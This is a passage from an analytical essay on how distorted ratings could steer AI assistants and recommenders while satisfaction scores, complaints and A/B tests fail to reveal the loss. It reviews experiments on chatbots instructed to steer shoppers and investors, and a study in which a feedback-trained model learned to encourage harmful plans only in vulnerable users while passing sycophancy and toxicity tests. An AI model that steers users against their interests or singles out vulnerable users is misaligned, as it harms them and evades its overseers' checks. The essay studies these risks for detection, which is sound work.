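Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, tested whether a chatbot can steer shoppers towards more expensive goods. According to their article in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, 265 participants each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they did not spend. Each used ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within their budget.

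People who used the customised chatbot spent over €1 more on average than people who used search, but their purchases had no better Amazon ratings. The chatbot users did not detect any manipulation. A shopper can easily check that a black T-shirt costs €12 before buying it, without knowing that a similar one is on sale for €11.

This result calls for caution. Amazon ratings are a crude measure of quality, and two shirts with the same rating may differ in ways that matter to the buyer. The ordinary chatbots also raised spending, though by less, because they tended to recommend established brands, so the instruction to steer accounts for only part of the extra euro spent.

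In the bookshop, readers rated their experience with chat above search. In Zac and Gal's study, by contrast, chatbot users reported lower trust than search users and found the task harder. A company might have taken this as a warning, but it applied to AI users in general, so it would not have shown that one chatbot was steering users towards expensive goods.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, went further and designed a choice with a right answer. Participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They chose a fixed amount to put into an index fund each time, and then picked one of two providers. Both providers' funds followed the same invented index, so only the fees differed:

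| | Fee on each purchase | Fee on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 2 units | 9% |
| Provider B | 6 units | 3% |

If x is the amount a participant invests each time, the final value of the fund is

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth,

where growth depends only on the index and is the same for both providers. For someone who invests all 100 units, A gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 times growth, and B gives 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 times growth. B is therefore better whatever happens to the index. For anyone who invests 66 units or less, A is better.

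Without advice, 64% of participants picked the better provider. When a chatbot promoted that provider, 87% did, and when it promoted the worse one, only 34% did. Participants who learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their decision were just as easy to steer. Competence also offered little protection. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 88% found the better provider unaided, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

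People were less satisfied with the chatbot's advice when it promoted the worse provider. They rated the advice 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one, a statistically significant difference. The gap was smaller but in the same direction for the bank's chatbot. This is evidence against the claim that satisfaction scores miss bad advice, and Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low scores could prompt an audit.

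A company whose chatbot always promoted the worse provider would see only the 3.75. That is a respectable score, and it would not look suspicious unless the company also had the 4.08 to compare it with.

The average may also have fallen because of people who were not harmed. About a third of participants overruled the bad advice and chose the better provider. If those who followed it were as satisfied as people who received good advice (4.08), an average of about 3.1 among those who overruled it would bring the overall score down to 3.75. This split is hypothetical, but it shows that the average can fall without the people who lost money being dissatisfied.

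Satisfaction fell by a third of a point even though the sums were tiny. Under the experiment's rules, someone who invested everything lost about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse provider, and nobody could expect to lose more than 9 pence. The money alone is unlikely to explain the fall. A more plausible reason is that participants could see both providers' fees and some worked out that the advice was wrong. If so, even a small loss can affect satisfaction when people can see the better option, whereas the hotel guest who loses a larger sum, $10, cannot see the other hotel.

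For most products, the best choice differs from person to person, so a researcher has to find out what each person wants before the steering begins. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) first elicits people's preferences and then has them choose with the help of personalised recommendation algorithms. People picked options of higher expected value when the algorithm served only their interests. A design like this can measure how much each user loses with a biased algorithm. In a draft from February 2026, Schleef also reported that people were willing to pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they could gain from them, which fits the idea that users do not see what they are missing.

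### From instructions to distorted data

All the purchases in these experiments were small, free or imaginary. People choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment have more reason to check the advice, and would probably do so more often. Salvi and colleagues also asked readers not to look up the books on the web. This kept outside information from affecting the results, but it also removed a second source that suspicious shoppers could normally check.

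Each experiment also covered a single session. The bookshop experiment took about 11 minutes, including the surveys. Someone who uses the same assistant for a year might come to trust it more, or might learn to distrust its enthusiasm after it recommends a few dull novels. Salvi and colleagues expect that detection may rise as people learn that AI persuasion exists.

A more serious limitation is that the chatbots steered people because researchers had instructed them to. In signal capture, distorted data causes the steering, and its effect on choices could be much larger or smaller.

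Distorted ratings might have a much smaller effect than persuasive chat, in which readers chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time. A captured assistant might only rank the chain's hotels higher, without criticizing the others. The closest match in the bookshop is the neutral chatbot, which put sponsored books first, and its readers chose them only 26.8% of the time.

On the other hand, readers in the bookshop always had alternatives, because only a fifth of the books on display were sponsored. A captured assistant could leave the better hotel out of its answer. It would not need to persuade anyone, since a guest who sees three of the chain's hotels will pick one of them or look elsewhere.

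Steering would probably be harder to detect in an assistant that only ranked or omitted hotels, because it would leave fewer traces than the persuasive chatbot, which described sponsored books at greater length and added caveats to the others. When the bookshop relied on ranking alone, detection accuracy was about 3%. To measure this directly, researchers could train one assistant on sound ratings and another on ratings distorted by an interested party, then randomly assign shoppers to them.

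## Satisfaction measured against expectations the system set

A travel assistant that chooses hotels also describes them beforehand, and after a few trips its choices will have shaped the traveller's idea of an ordinary hotel. If people judge a stay against what they expected, an assistant that sends them to worse hotels may also lower their expectations, so their satisfaction could hold steady while quality falls.

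### Expectation-disconfirmation theory

Marketing research has long held that people judge results against their expectations. *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (Oliver, 1980) treats satisfaction as a function of what a person expected and of "disconfirmation", which is how much better or worse the result was than expected. The expectation gap measures disconfirmation as the perceived quality of a result minus the quality the user expected, so a negative gap means disappointment.

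Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu inoculation, and the results supported the model for both groups. A flu inoculation is close to a credence good, since someone who stays healthy all winter can't tell whether the injection was the reason. Expectations can influence satisfaction more when the product gives so little evidence of whether it worked.

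Expectations can affect satisfaction in two opposite ways. Suppose a brochure praises a hotel too highly. A guest may be disappointed because the hotel falls short of the brochure, or she may lean towards the good opinion she had already formed and rate the hotel higher than she otherwise would. Psychologists call the second effect assimilation. A simple formula, which is only an illustration, has room for both effects and for quality itself. If P is perceived quality and E is expected quality, then

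satisfaction = q × P + e × E + g × (P − E),

where q is the weight on quality, e the weight on assimilation and g the weight on the expectation gap. Praise that raises E without changing P raises satisfaction if e is larger than g, and lowers it if g is larger.

Suppose quality falls and expectations fully catch up, so that E equals P. The gap disappears, but satisfaction is then (q + e) × P, which is still lower than before. Scores return to their old level only if q and e are both zero. So the argument that adapting expectations hide a decline depends on how much weight people give to the gap compared with everything else.

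Customers seem to give a lot of weight to disconfirmation, the difference between what they expected and what they got. *Customer Satisfaction* (Szymanski and Henard, 2001) pooled 50 studies and found that disconfirmation and equity (the customer's sense of having had a fair deal) had the strongest average relationships with satisfaction. *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck, 2025), also a meta-analysis, found correlations of about 0.6 between satisfaction and direct survey questions about disconfirmation. Some of that correlation may come from the wording, since "Was it better than you expected?" is not very different from "Were you satisfied?". Schiebler's dissertation, *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, similarly concludes that disconfirmation and satisfaction are very closely related psychologically.

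The dissertation also found that people's ratings move towards their expectations, and it identifies perceived performance as the crucial influence on satisfaction. In the formula, q and e are both above zero. The expectation gap alone can also mispredict satisfaction. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* notes that people are unlikely to be satisfied when a product merely confirms their low expectations. For example, a guest who expects a cold shower and gets one has an expectation gap of zero but is probably still dissatisfied.

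The third premise, that people judge satisfaction against what they expected, is therefore only partly true. As people's expectations adapt, they can hide some, perhaps most, of a fall in quality, but the rest should still show up in satisfaction scores.

### How quickly expectations catch up

How much a company sees also depends on the speed of the fall. In a simple model, expectations move a fixed fraction of the way towards experienced quality each week:

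E(next week) = E + a × (P − E).

The model is an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers for a real assistant. With a set to 0.2, expectations close a fifth of the gap each week. Quality and expectations both start at 80 on a 100-point scale.

In one case, quality drops overnight to 70 and stays there. The gap between quality and expectations starts at −10 and shrinks by a fifth each week, so after ten weeks it is −10 × 0.8¹⁰, or about −1.1. In the other case, quality falls by 0.1 points a week. The gap grows until expectations fall each week (by 0.2 times the gap) as much as quality does. Quality is then 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 points below expectations, and the gap stays that size however far quality has fallen.

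| Week | Quality after a sudden fall | Gap | Quality in a steady decline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −10 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | −3.3 | 79.5 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 70 | −1.1 | 79 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 | −0.5 |

After 100 weeks, service is 10 points worse for both groups of users. But the largest gap between expected and actual service is only a twentieth as big in the steady decline as it is after the sudden fall. If people complain only when a result is at least 2 points below what they expected, the sudden fall produces eight weeks of complaints and the steady decline produces none.

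That result depends on the threshold. Expectations fall by 10 points in both cases, and each week they fall by a fifth of the gap, so the weekly gaps eventually add up to 10/0.2 = 50 points in both. If each point of disappointment produced the same number of complaints, a slow decline would produce as many as a sudden one, but spread over about two years. The company would receive the complaints without the spike that usually prompts an investigation.

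The direct effect of quality also weakens the result. Suppose satisfaction gives equal weight to quality and to the gap (q and g are both 0.5, and e is zero) and starts at 40. The sudden fall in quality lowers it to 30, and it recovers to about 34.5 within ten weeks. In the steady decline, it falls by roughly 0.05 points a week and ends at a similar level, 34.75. That decline would be clear from scores two years apart, but probably not from week-to-week comparisons.

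The weekly step suits a chatbot or a video feed that people use every day. It suits hotels less well, because a traveller who books three times a year takes more than three years to reach ten stays. Her expectations probably come more from the assistant's description of each hotel than from what she learned on earlier stays.

### Ratings that follow the displayed prediction

Experiments on recommender systems have tested the effect of such descriptions in their simplest form, a number. Many recommenders show a predicted rating next to a film or programme, based on what the system has learned about the user. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. When people saw no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with their old ones. When they saw a prediction one point above or below their old rating, they tended to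 shift their new rating in the same direction.

The same experiments also provide evidence against the argument, because users could detect systems that manipulated their predictions, even without seeing the unmanipulated predictions. This suggests that distortion can damage trust even where it succeeds in changing ratings. But people who have seen a film can compare the prediction with their own opinion, and a whole point is a large error. The hotel guest has no such error to notice if the assistant describes the chain's hotel accurately.

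Cosley and colleagues' users were rating films from memory, so they may have relied on the prediction where their memory had faded. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, removed that possibility by having people rate a programme as soon as they had watched it. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them saw a rating of 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5 that was presented as a recommender system's prediction for them, but the researchers had invented both numbers.

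| Prediction on the screen | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5, shown before the episode | 3.48 |
| 4.5, shown after the episode | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5, shown after the episode | 2.88 |
| 1.5, shown before the episode | 2.78 |

Each group had only about 30 people, but the difference between high and low predictions was clearly significant. The timing of the prediction made no detectable difference, which is useful evidence because a prediction shown after the episode can't have made it more enjoyable to watch. Adomavicius and colleagues suggest that the effect probably arises while people decide on a rating. If so, the prediction changes people's ratings more than their enjoyment.

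Trust in the system made a difference. Two other groups read that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. Their average ratings were 3.08 after a high prediction and 2.83 after a low one, a difference that was not statistically significant. An assistant that users trust can therefore probably shift its own ratings more than an assistant they doubt.

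The second experiment used a working recommender, which predicted how each of 197 people would rate a programme they had not seen. The researchers showed them that prediction, a version raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 points above the system's true prediction, and people who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. Those who saw the true prediction rated it 0.13 points above, almost exactly the same as those who saw none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers varied the size of the change. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the change.

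In both television experiments, the high and low predictions were about 3 points apart, and the resulting ratings differed by 0.70 points in one and 0.52 in the other. Each extra point of prediction therefore added about 0.2 points to the rating. Inflated predictions raised the ratings, so assimilation had a stronger effect than disappointment in these experiments.

A captured system might therefore protect its ratings by praising what it recommends, even before users' expectations fall. Suppose honest guests would rate the chain's hotel 3.5, but the assistant displays a prediction of 4.5. If each extra point of prediction raises ratings by 0.2 points, those guests would rate it 3.7. The company could still see that its predictions for this hotel were 0.8 points too high, and honest ratings would gradually correct them unless the chain kept adding false ones. An accurate prediction is safer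 for the chain, because if the assistant displays 3.5 and guests give 3.5, the company would see no error, even though a better hotel was available.

Displayed predictions also affect later training. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that the ratings they distort contaminate the system's inputs and worsen future recommendations, and it explores an algorithm that adjusts the ratings afterwards. The company can make this correction because it knows which predictions it displayed, but the correction would not remove a hotel chain's false ratings, which the company does not know about.

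The figure of 0.2 may not apply to chatbots, because they put their predictions into prose. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, high expectations protected the misleading chatbot's ratings only until buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, which suggests one limit on the effect. Vague praise may protect ratings for longer, since "a charming hotel" is harder to refute than "8K resolution". A researcher could measure this by having a chatbot describe the same hotel to different guests with more or less enthusiasm, then comparing their ratings after the stay.

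### Expecting less and wanting less

A person who no longer complains about worse hotels may have stopped expecting better ones or may have stopped wanting them. Philosophers have mostly written about the second possibility, which they call adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses people whose wants shrink to fit what they can get, without their choosing it. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen used similar cases to criticise measures of welfare that rely on contentment. Someone who has lived in poverty for years may learn to want little, and a survey that found her content would miss how badly off she was.

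The fable is ambiguous. A fox who believes the grapes are sour may still love sweet ones, in which case only his belief about these grapes has changed. That is closer to adapted expectations, where a person still wants the better thing but no longer expects to get it.

Signal capture involves only adapted expectations, because by definition it leaves people's wants unchanged. After two years of noisy hotels, a guest who values a quiet room may assume that all hotels in her price range are noisy, and she may stop mentioning the noise in her reviews. If she still values quiet as much as she did, she would gain as much as ever from a quiet hotel at the same price, so her counterfactual loss has not shrunk. Under adaptive preferences, she would have stopped caring about quiet, and by her present values she would lose nothing by missing the quiet hotel. One could still argue that she had been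 wronged, but only by appealing to her earlier wants or to some standard other than her wants, which raises the problem of preference change.

Adapted expectations and adaptive preferences look the same in a satisfaction survey, but they lead to different behaviour once people experience the better option. A guest with adapted expectations is pleasantly surprised by the quiet hotel and books it again, while a guest with adaptive preferences is indifferent to it. Offering the quiet hotel is a weaker test than having the guest spend a night there, because someone who has come to expect noise may not believe the promise of quiet and may refuse even if she wants it.

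Survey wording could also help to separate the guest whose expectations have adapted from the guest who no longer cares. TheorizeIt lists desires and ideals among the standards that researchers have proposed as alternatives to expectations. The guest with adapted expectations says yes when asked whether the hotel was as she expected, but no when asked whether it was as quiet as she would like. The guest who no longer cares has no such complaint. This works for a quality that a guest can name and judge, but it would not help the traveller in the invented example, who has no complaint about her room.

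### A user who has known only the captured system

The distinction is harder to apply to someone with no earlier experience. An 18-year-old might book her first hotel through a captured assistant and use it for every trip afterwards. Her expectations would never fall, because she formed them on the service she was already getting. In the model, E equals P from her first few stays, so the gap stays near zero and she has no decline to notice. After a few years there may be many users like her, even if long-standing users never adapt. If a service replaces 5% of its users every month, only about 54% of those who remember the old quality remain after a year.

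She wants sleep, a short walk to the beach and money left over for dinner, and she did not learn to want these from the assistant. A hotel that gives her more of them for the same price is better by her own standards, so in that sense she "still" wants it, even if she has never known or imagined such a hotel. The $10 loss applies to her as much as to an experienced traveller. She is also the clearest example of a user who is silent but not resigned, because she has not given up on anything.

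The answer is less convincing for tastes that the system helped to form. Suppose a record company distorts the ratings behind a music service, and a boy hears almost nothing but that company's artists from the age of ten. At 20 he prefers them to anything else. He has no earlier taste to compare with this one, and a blind listening test would only confirm what he likes now. Comparing him with similar people who grew up with other services might show that the distorted service changed what its users enjoy, but it would not show which music he "really" wants. The distortion began as signal capture, but for this listener it has also become an influence on preferences, and the counterfactual loss no longer has a clear value.

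The argument is therefore strongest where people's wants come from outside the system, as with price, comfort, health or a correct answer, and weakest for entertainment, where recommenders are most common.

### Expectations from outside the system

The most serious objection to the third premise is that users' expectations don't come only from the system. People remember earlier versions of a product, use rival products, read reviews in the press and know what competent work looks like in their own field. TheorizeIt's list of comparison standards includes past experience with products and brands, so the theory already allows for expectations from outside the system.

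People also have their own idea of what they will enjoy. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) examined how users of the film site MovieLens predicted their own ratings of films they had not yet seen. Their predictions were more accurate than those of recommender systems. People who can predict their own reactions better than the system can are not taking all their expectations from it. But they need to know which film they are predicting their reaction to, so this skill protects them more from overpraised films than from the omission of good ones.

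The model can include an outside standard if 70% of the standard a user applies comes from her adapting expectations and 30% comes from a fixed outside reference of 80 points. After the sudden fall to 70, her adapting expectations eventually reach 70, but her overall standard falls only to 73, so the gap settles at −3 instead of closing. In the steady decline, the gap reaches about −3.4 after 100 weeks and keeps growing as long as quality keeps falling, whereas before it leveled off at half a point.

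So even a modest outside standard overturns the model's most striking result, that quality could fall indefinitely with hardly any disappointment. A programmer who knows code should pass its tests will not get used to an assistant whose code fails them. People who use two chatbots every day are also unlikely to accept one becoming much worse than the other. The objection therefore holds for large declines in something users can judge.

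Outside standards can shift, though. If rival systems learn from the same distorted reviews, they all get worse together, which lowers the standard users compare them against. Users forget how an earlier version behaved, and new users never used it. Press reviewers mostly test what is easy to test, such as speed or factual errors, and few would check whether an assistant recommends one hotel chain slightly too often.

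Professional standards are firmer, but most only set a minimum. A doctor can tell that a recommended drug is suitable and its dose correct without noticing that the assistant chose it over an equally suitable drug at half the price. Similarly, a $150 room worth $180 to the hotel guest meets any reasonable standard she might bring from a guidebook, a friend or an earlier trip, and so does the room worth $190.

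## Small losses spread over many people

A diffuse harm is a loss that is small for each person but large in total. In the invented example, 2 million travellers a year lose $10 each, for a total of $20 million. Even a traveller who learned of the better hotel would still have to decide whether $10 was worth complaining about.

### When a complaint is worth making

In money terms, a complaint is worth making only if

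p × B > C,

where B is what the user gains if the complaint succeeds, p is the probability that it does, and C is the cost of complaining in time and trouble.

Suppose the traveller values her time at $20 an hour and would need 15 minutes to write to the company, so C is $5. If she has a one-in-five chance of getting her $10 back, the expected benefit is $2, and she is better off not writing. Writing would be worthwhile only if her chance of getting the money back were above 50%.

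But she doesn't yet know that she lost anything, and only one user in five did. Even if a complaint were free and certain to succeed, checking her booking would gain her only 0.2 × $10 = $2 on average, the value of six minutes of her time.

People also complain because they are angry or want to warn others, and an angry guest may well spend an hour disputing a $10 charge. But this guest won't be angry about her loss unless she finds out about it.

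Small losses explain a lack of complaints much less well when complaining takes almost no effort. A thumbs-down takes a second, so even slight irritation should be enough to prompt one. If the guest doesn't press it, she probably sees nothing wrong. The size of the loss matters more for steps that take more effort, such as looking for evidence or writing to a regulator. The fourth premise, that each loss is too small to act on, therefore applies mainly to people who already suspect something.

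### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

A complaint that led the company to clean up its data would be worth $20 million a year to users, but the person who made it would receive only her own $10. The economist Mancur Olson analysed this mismatch in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Let V be the value of some shared benefit to a whole group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the cost of obtaining it. A self-interested member will pay for it alone only if

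F × V > C.

Suppose an investigation that would expose the distortion costs $100,000. It would gain users $20 million in the first year, but that is only $10 for each of the 2 million people affected, so none of them will fund it alone. They would also struggle to fund it together, because each would benefit whether or not they contributed.

The hotel chain doesn't face this problem, because it keeps the whole gain. If the distortion brings in $5 million a year in extra profit and costs $1 million to maintain, the chain goes ahead, even though its net gain of $4 million is only a fifth of what users lose.

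Olson concluded that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Large groups can still organise if they can compel people to pay, as governments do with taxes, or offer something that only contributors receive. For example, a consumer association can sell product test results to subscribers and spend some of the money on campaigns. People are also less selfish than the formula assumes, and many write reviews for strangers without reward.

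### Naming, blaming and claiming

Olson's argument applies to people who know what they stand to gain. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, started earlier, with people who may not know that anything is wrong. They described three steps between an injury and a request for a remedy:

1. **Naming:** a person recognises that an experience has harmed her.
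2. **Blaming:** she holds someone else responsible and believes that something could be done about it.
3. **Claiming:** she tells whoever she holds responsible and asks for a remedy.

One of their examples is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation claims only when they came to see this as a problem.

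The hotel guest's loss never gets past the naming stage because the guest doesn't notice it. Kritzer, who built on this framework, calls the obstacle there the "recognition barrier". The shipyard workers had a symptom to notice, but nothing about the guest's pleasant room suggests a loss.

If she got past naming, she would probably not reach blaming. She might come across the other hotel a month later and wish she had stayed there, but she would probably put it down to bad luck. Under Felstiner and colleagues' definition, that is only a wish until she holds someone responsible. If she did blame someone, it would probably be the company behind the assistant, which may know nothing about the distortion. She would weigh $10 against the trouble of complaining only if she reached claiming.

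Felstiner and colleagues believed that most injuries that never become disputes drop out early, and that naming, or recognizing that one has been injured, may matter more than any later decision. Their paper offers a framework and little data, partly because naming is hard to study. For example, asking workers about their breathing may prompt them to notice a problem.

They suggested two ways to find harm without relying on victims to come forward. A researcher can inspect documents, such as loan contracts with unfair terms, or compare how many people are harmed with how many know it. For example, if 30% of people exposed to radiation will develop cancer and only 10% know they are ill, the other 20% are ill or will become ill without knowing it.

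### How many people complain about problems they notice

Official surveys measure what people do after they have noticed a problem. For *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024*, Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues (2025) asked more than 6,300 people about problems with purchases that had caused stress, cost money or taken up time. The survey was for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. An estimated 72% of UK consumers had at least one such problem in the 12 months to spring 2024, and they took some action on 78% of the problems.

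The European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2025) found a similar pattern across the EU. In interviews in November 2024, 17% of people reported a problem in the past year that they had acted on and 6% reported one that they hadn't, so about a quarter of those with a problem did nothing about it.

| Reason for doing nothing | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Problem not serious enough (UK) or sums too small (EU) | 27% | 45% |
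| Unlikely to succeed | 21% | 51% |
| Would take too long | 6% | 57% |
| Process too complicated | 6% or less | 43% |
| Unclear how or where to complain | 6% or less | 41% |

The EU percentages are higher largely because people could give several reasons, whereas the UK figures add up to about 100%.

These results are partly evidence against the fourth premise, because most people who notice a problem do something about it. But the amount at stake affects whether they act. In the UK survey, the median value of the product was £100 where people acted, £60 where they did not, and £30 where they thought the problem was not serious enough. Where they expected to fail, the median was £189. That fits the complaint condition, since a low chance of success can deter people even when a lot of money is at stake.

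However, both surveys cover only problems that people noticed. CTSI, the UK's professional body for trading standards officers, warned that the British figures include only "known or perceived" harm and probably understate the total considerably. A guest who unknowingly lost $10 because of distorted ratings would not appear in either survey. The 78% therefore measures how often people act on problems they have identified, and it cannot be used to predict complaints about unnoticed losses.

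### Mild manipulation and backlash

An experiment on manipulative website design suggests that steering people gently can be effective without making them angry. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, studied interfaces that knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into certain actions. They told a representative sample of Americans that they were already enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, and randomly varied how difficult it was to decline. In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) gave these results:

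| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild manipulation | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive manipulation | 42% | 37% |

The difference between the two columns shows roughly how many people left. The drop from 42% to 37% implies that about one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version, compared with only a few per cent for the mild version.

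Participants also rated their mood, how free they had felt to refuse, and their interest in a follow-up survey by the same researchers. Luguri and Strahilevitz found a strong backlash against the aggressive version but not against the mild one, which still produced about 15 more sign-ups per 100 people than the neutral version. A company that judged its designs by sign-ups and users' reactions could easily have dropped the aggressive version and kept the mild one. Luguri and Strahilevitz concluded that the case for regulation is strongest for subtle manipulation.

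The researchers distinguish these designs from marketing that tries to change what people want, because most manipulative designs get people to act against preferences they still hold. In that respect the designs resemble signal capture. The researchers told everyone the truth at the end of the session, so the experiment could not measure how many people would have complained after finding the plan on a bank statement. A hotel guest's statement, by contrast, would show only the price she had agreed to pay.

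### Detecting a drop of a hundredth of a star

With enough ratings, a company could detect a small loss without any complaints. Suppose affected guests rate the chain's hotel 0.05 stars lower, on average, than they would have rated the better one. Since they make up a fifth of all users, the overall average falls by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 stars. To look for this drop, the company could randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant, one trained on the distorted data and one on sound data. The number of users it needs in each group, or "arm", is about

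n = 16 × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the drop.

The 16 reflects two conventions. A 5% significance level means that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and it corresponds to 1.96 standard errors. A power of 80% means that the test detects a real drop of size δ 80% of the time, and it adds 0.84. Both averages are uncertain, which doubles the result, so the factor is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, or about 16. For ratings with a standard deviation of one star, the formula gives:

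| Average drop in stars | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |

Detecting a drop of 0.01 stars takes 320,000 ratings across the two arms. An assistant with 10 million bookings a year would collect that many in 12 days if every guest left a rating, but it would take nearly eight months if only one guest in 20 did.

An outsider would find the drop much harder to detect. A consumer group that recruited 1,000 travellers per arm could reliably detect a drop of about 0.13 stars, 13 times the actual one. If it had to pay for the 320,000 nights needed to detect the actual drop, at $150 each, the test would cost $48 million, more than twice what users lose in a year.

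The drop is hard to detect mostly because four in five guests lost nothing, which dilutes the average. A test limited to affected guests would only need 6,400 per arm to detect their drop of 0.05 stars. But to identify those guests, the company would have to know what the assistant would have recommended without the distortion.

Even a company that found the drop might ignore it, because a hundredth of a star looks trivial and the rating doesn't show that the drop represents $20 million. A manager would probably release a version with that drawback if it also raised bookings.

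The test can also detect the distortion only if the company has undistorted data to use in one arm. Companies usually run such tests to compare two designs, such as an old and a new ranking method, and both may learn from the same ratings. If the distortion makes both designs send guests to the chain's hotels equally often, its effect cancels out, and the test would not detect it even with 160 million users per arm.

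### Heavy harm to a few

Averages can also hide heavy harm to a small group. Suppose the distortion cost 20,000 users $1,000 each, perhaps because they needed a wheelchair-accessible room and had to rebook at the last minute. The total would again be $20 million, or an average of $2 across all users. If 2% of users rated the service half a star lower and nobody else changed their rating, the average rating would fall by 0.01 stars. A test would again need about 160,000 users per arm to detect that drop.

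People who lose $1,000 have good reason to complain, since even a one-in-ten chance of getting it back is worth $100. They would often know about the loss, as the travellers who had to rebook certainly would. But the people who lose most are not always the most likely to act. Addario and colleagues found that people with long-term health conditions were more likely both to lose large sums and to take no action. People in financial difficulty showed a similar pattern. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, less educated participants were more susceptible to mild manipulation.

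A typical loss can also be a misleading guide to the total. Addario and colleagues estimated that UK consumers lost £71.2 billion through 295 million problems, an average of about £240 each. The median loss was only £32, so a minority of problems must account for most of the money.

A system trained on user feedback can learn to single out such a minority. In an early demonstration, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to act as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Most of these users rated sound advice highly, but a few preferred to be encouraged to go ahead. The background descriptions of those few suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

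Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the trained model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller percentages. It also appeared when the descriptions did not call these users gullible, so the model could rely on other cues. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original, which makes sense if the tests lacked the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

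Williams and colleagues used language models to supply all the feedback and ran no experiments with real users. Their result therefore shows that training can produce this pattern, but not how often it happens in real products. The flattery that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o update is not evidence of harm aimed at a vulnerable minority. Nobody deliberately distorted the feedback in the simulation, but an interested party could presumably get a similar result by distorting ratings for just one type of traveller.

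Breaking down the results by group makes such harm much easier to find. If the company knew which 2% of users to examine, 64 of them per arm would be enough to detect a drop of half a star. But it is hard to know which groups to examine, and a company that tested 100 groups at the 5% level would expect about five false alarms even if nobody had been harmed.

### Organisations that add up small losses

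One objection to the fourth premise is that individuals don't have to act alone. Journalists, consumer groups, lawyers and regulators can take up a loss that no single user would pursue. A class action can combine 2 million losses of $10 into a $20 million claim, which is well worth a law firm's time.

Regulators can also make distortion unprofitable. Under a 2024 law, the CMA and UK courts can impose penalties of up to 10% of turnover, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Dearden, 2025, *Consumers*). If the hotel chain had a turnover of $1 billion, it would risk a penalty of up to $100 million for a net gain of $4 million a year. A 4% chance each year of the maximum penalty would be enough to wipe out that gain.

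These organisations can act even when each loss is small, but they still need a reason to investigate. A journalist needs a source, a leaked document or a visible pattern. A class action usually needs at least one person who can plausibly show a loss and say what caused it before a court will order a company to hand over internal records. Regulators cannot investigate everything, so they use complaints to help decide where to start.

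Few problems reach consumer organisations, public authorities or courts, even when people have noticed them. When people in the UK survey acted on a problem, they contacted a consumer rights organisation in 4% of cases (about 3% of all reported problems) and took legal action in 1%. The EU figures are higher. Among people who acted on a problem, 15% complained to a public authority, 14% complained to a consumer association or European consumer centre, and 4% joined a collective action.

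Suspect practices are easier to investigate when they are visible. Anyone can copy a manipulative web page and test it against a neutral one, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did. They propose treating a design as unlawful if it more than doubles the acceptance rate. An outsider can count how often a travel assistant recommends a chain, but cannot easily tell how often it would do so with undistorted ratings.

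Another hotel company may be the most likely organisation to start an investigation. In the invented example, the 2 million diverted bookings would be worth $300 million a year to other hotels at $150 each. A competitor that lost a tenth of them would lose $30 million in revenue, enough to justify a $100,000 investigation. It might notice if its bookings fell suddenly, but there would be no such fall if the distortion had been there from the start. If the losses were spread over 20,000 independent hotels, each would lose only 100 bookings a year and might attribute the loss to bad weather. A competitor that discovered the distortion might also distort the ratings in its own favour instead of reporting it.

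## Ratings, trust scores and leaderboards as a check

If neither guests nor competitors report a problem, the company can still check its own scores. But a rising average rating may not mean that the travel assistant's recommendations are getting better. The assistant learned from ratings, so whatever distorted its training may also have distorted the score.

### Value, bias and noise

A single rating can be written as

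R = v + b + ε,

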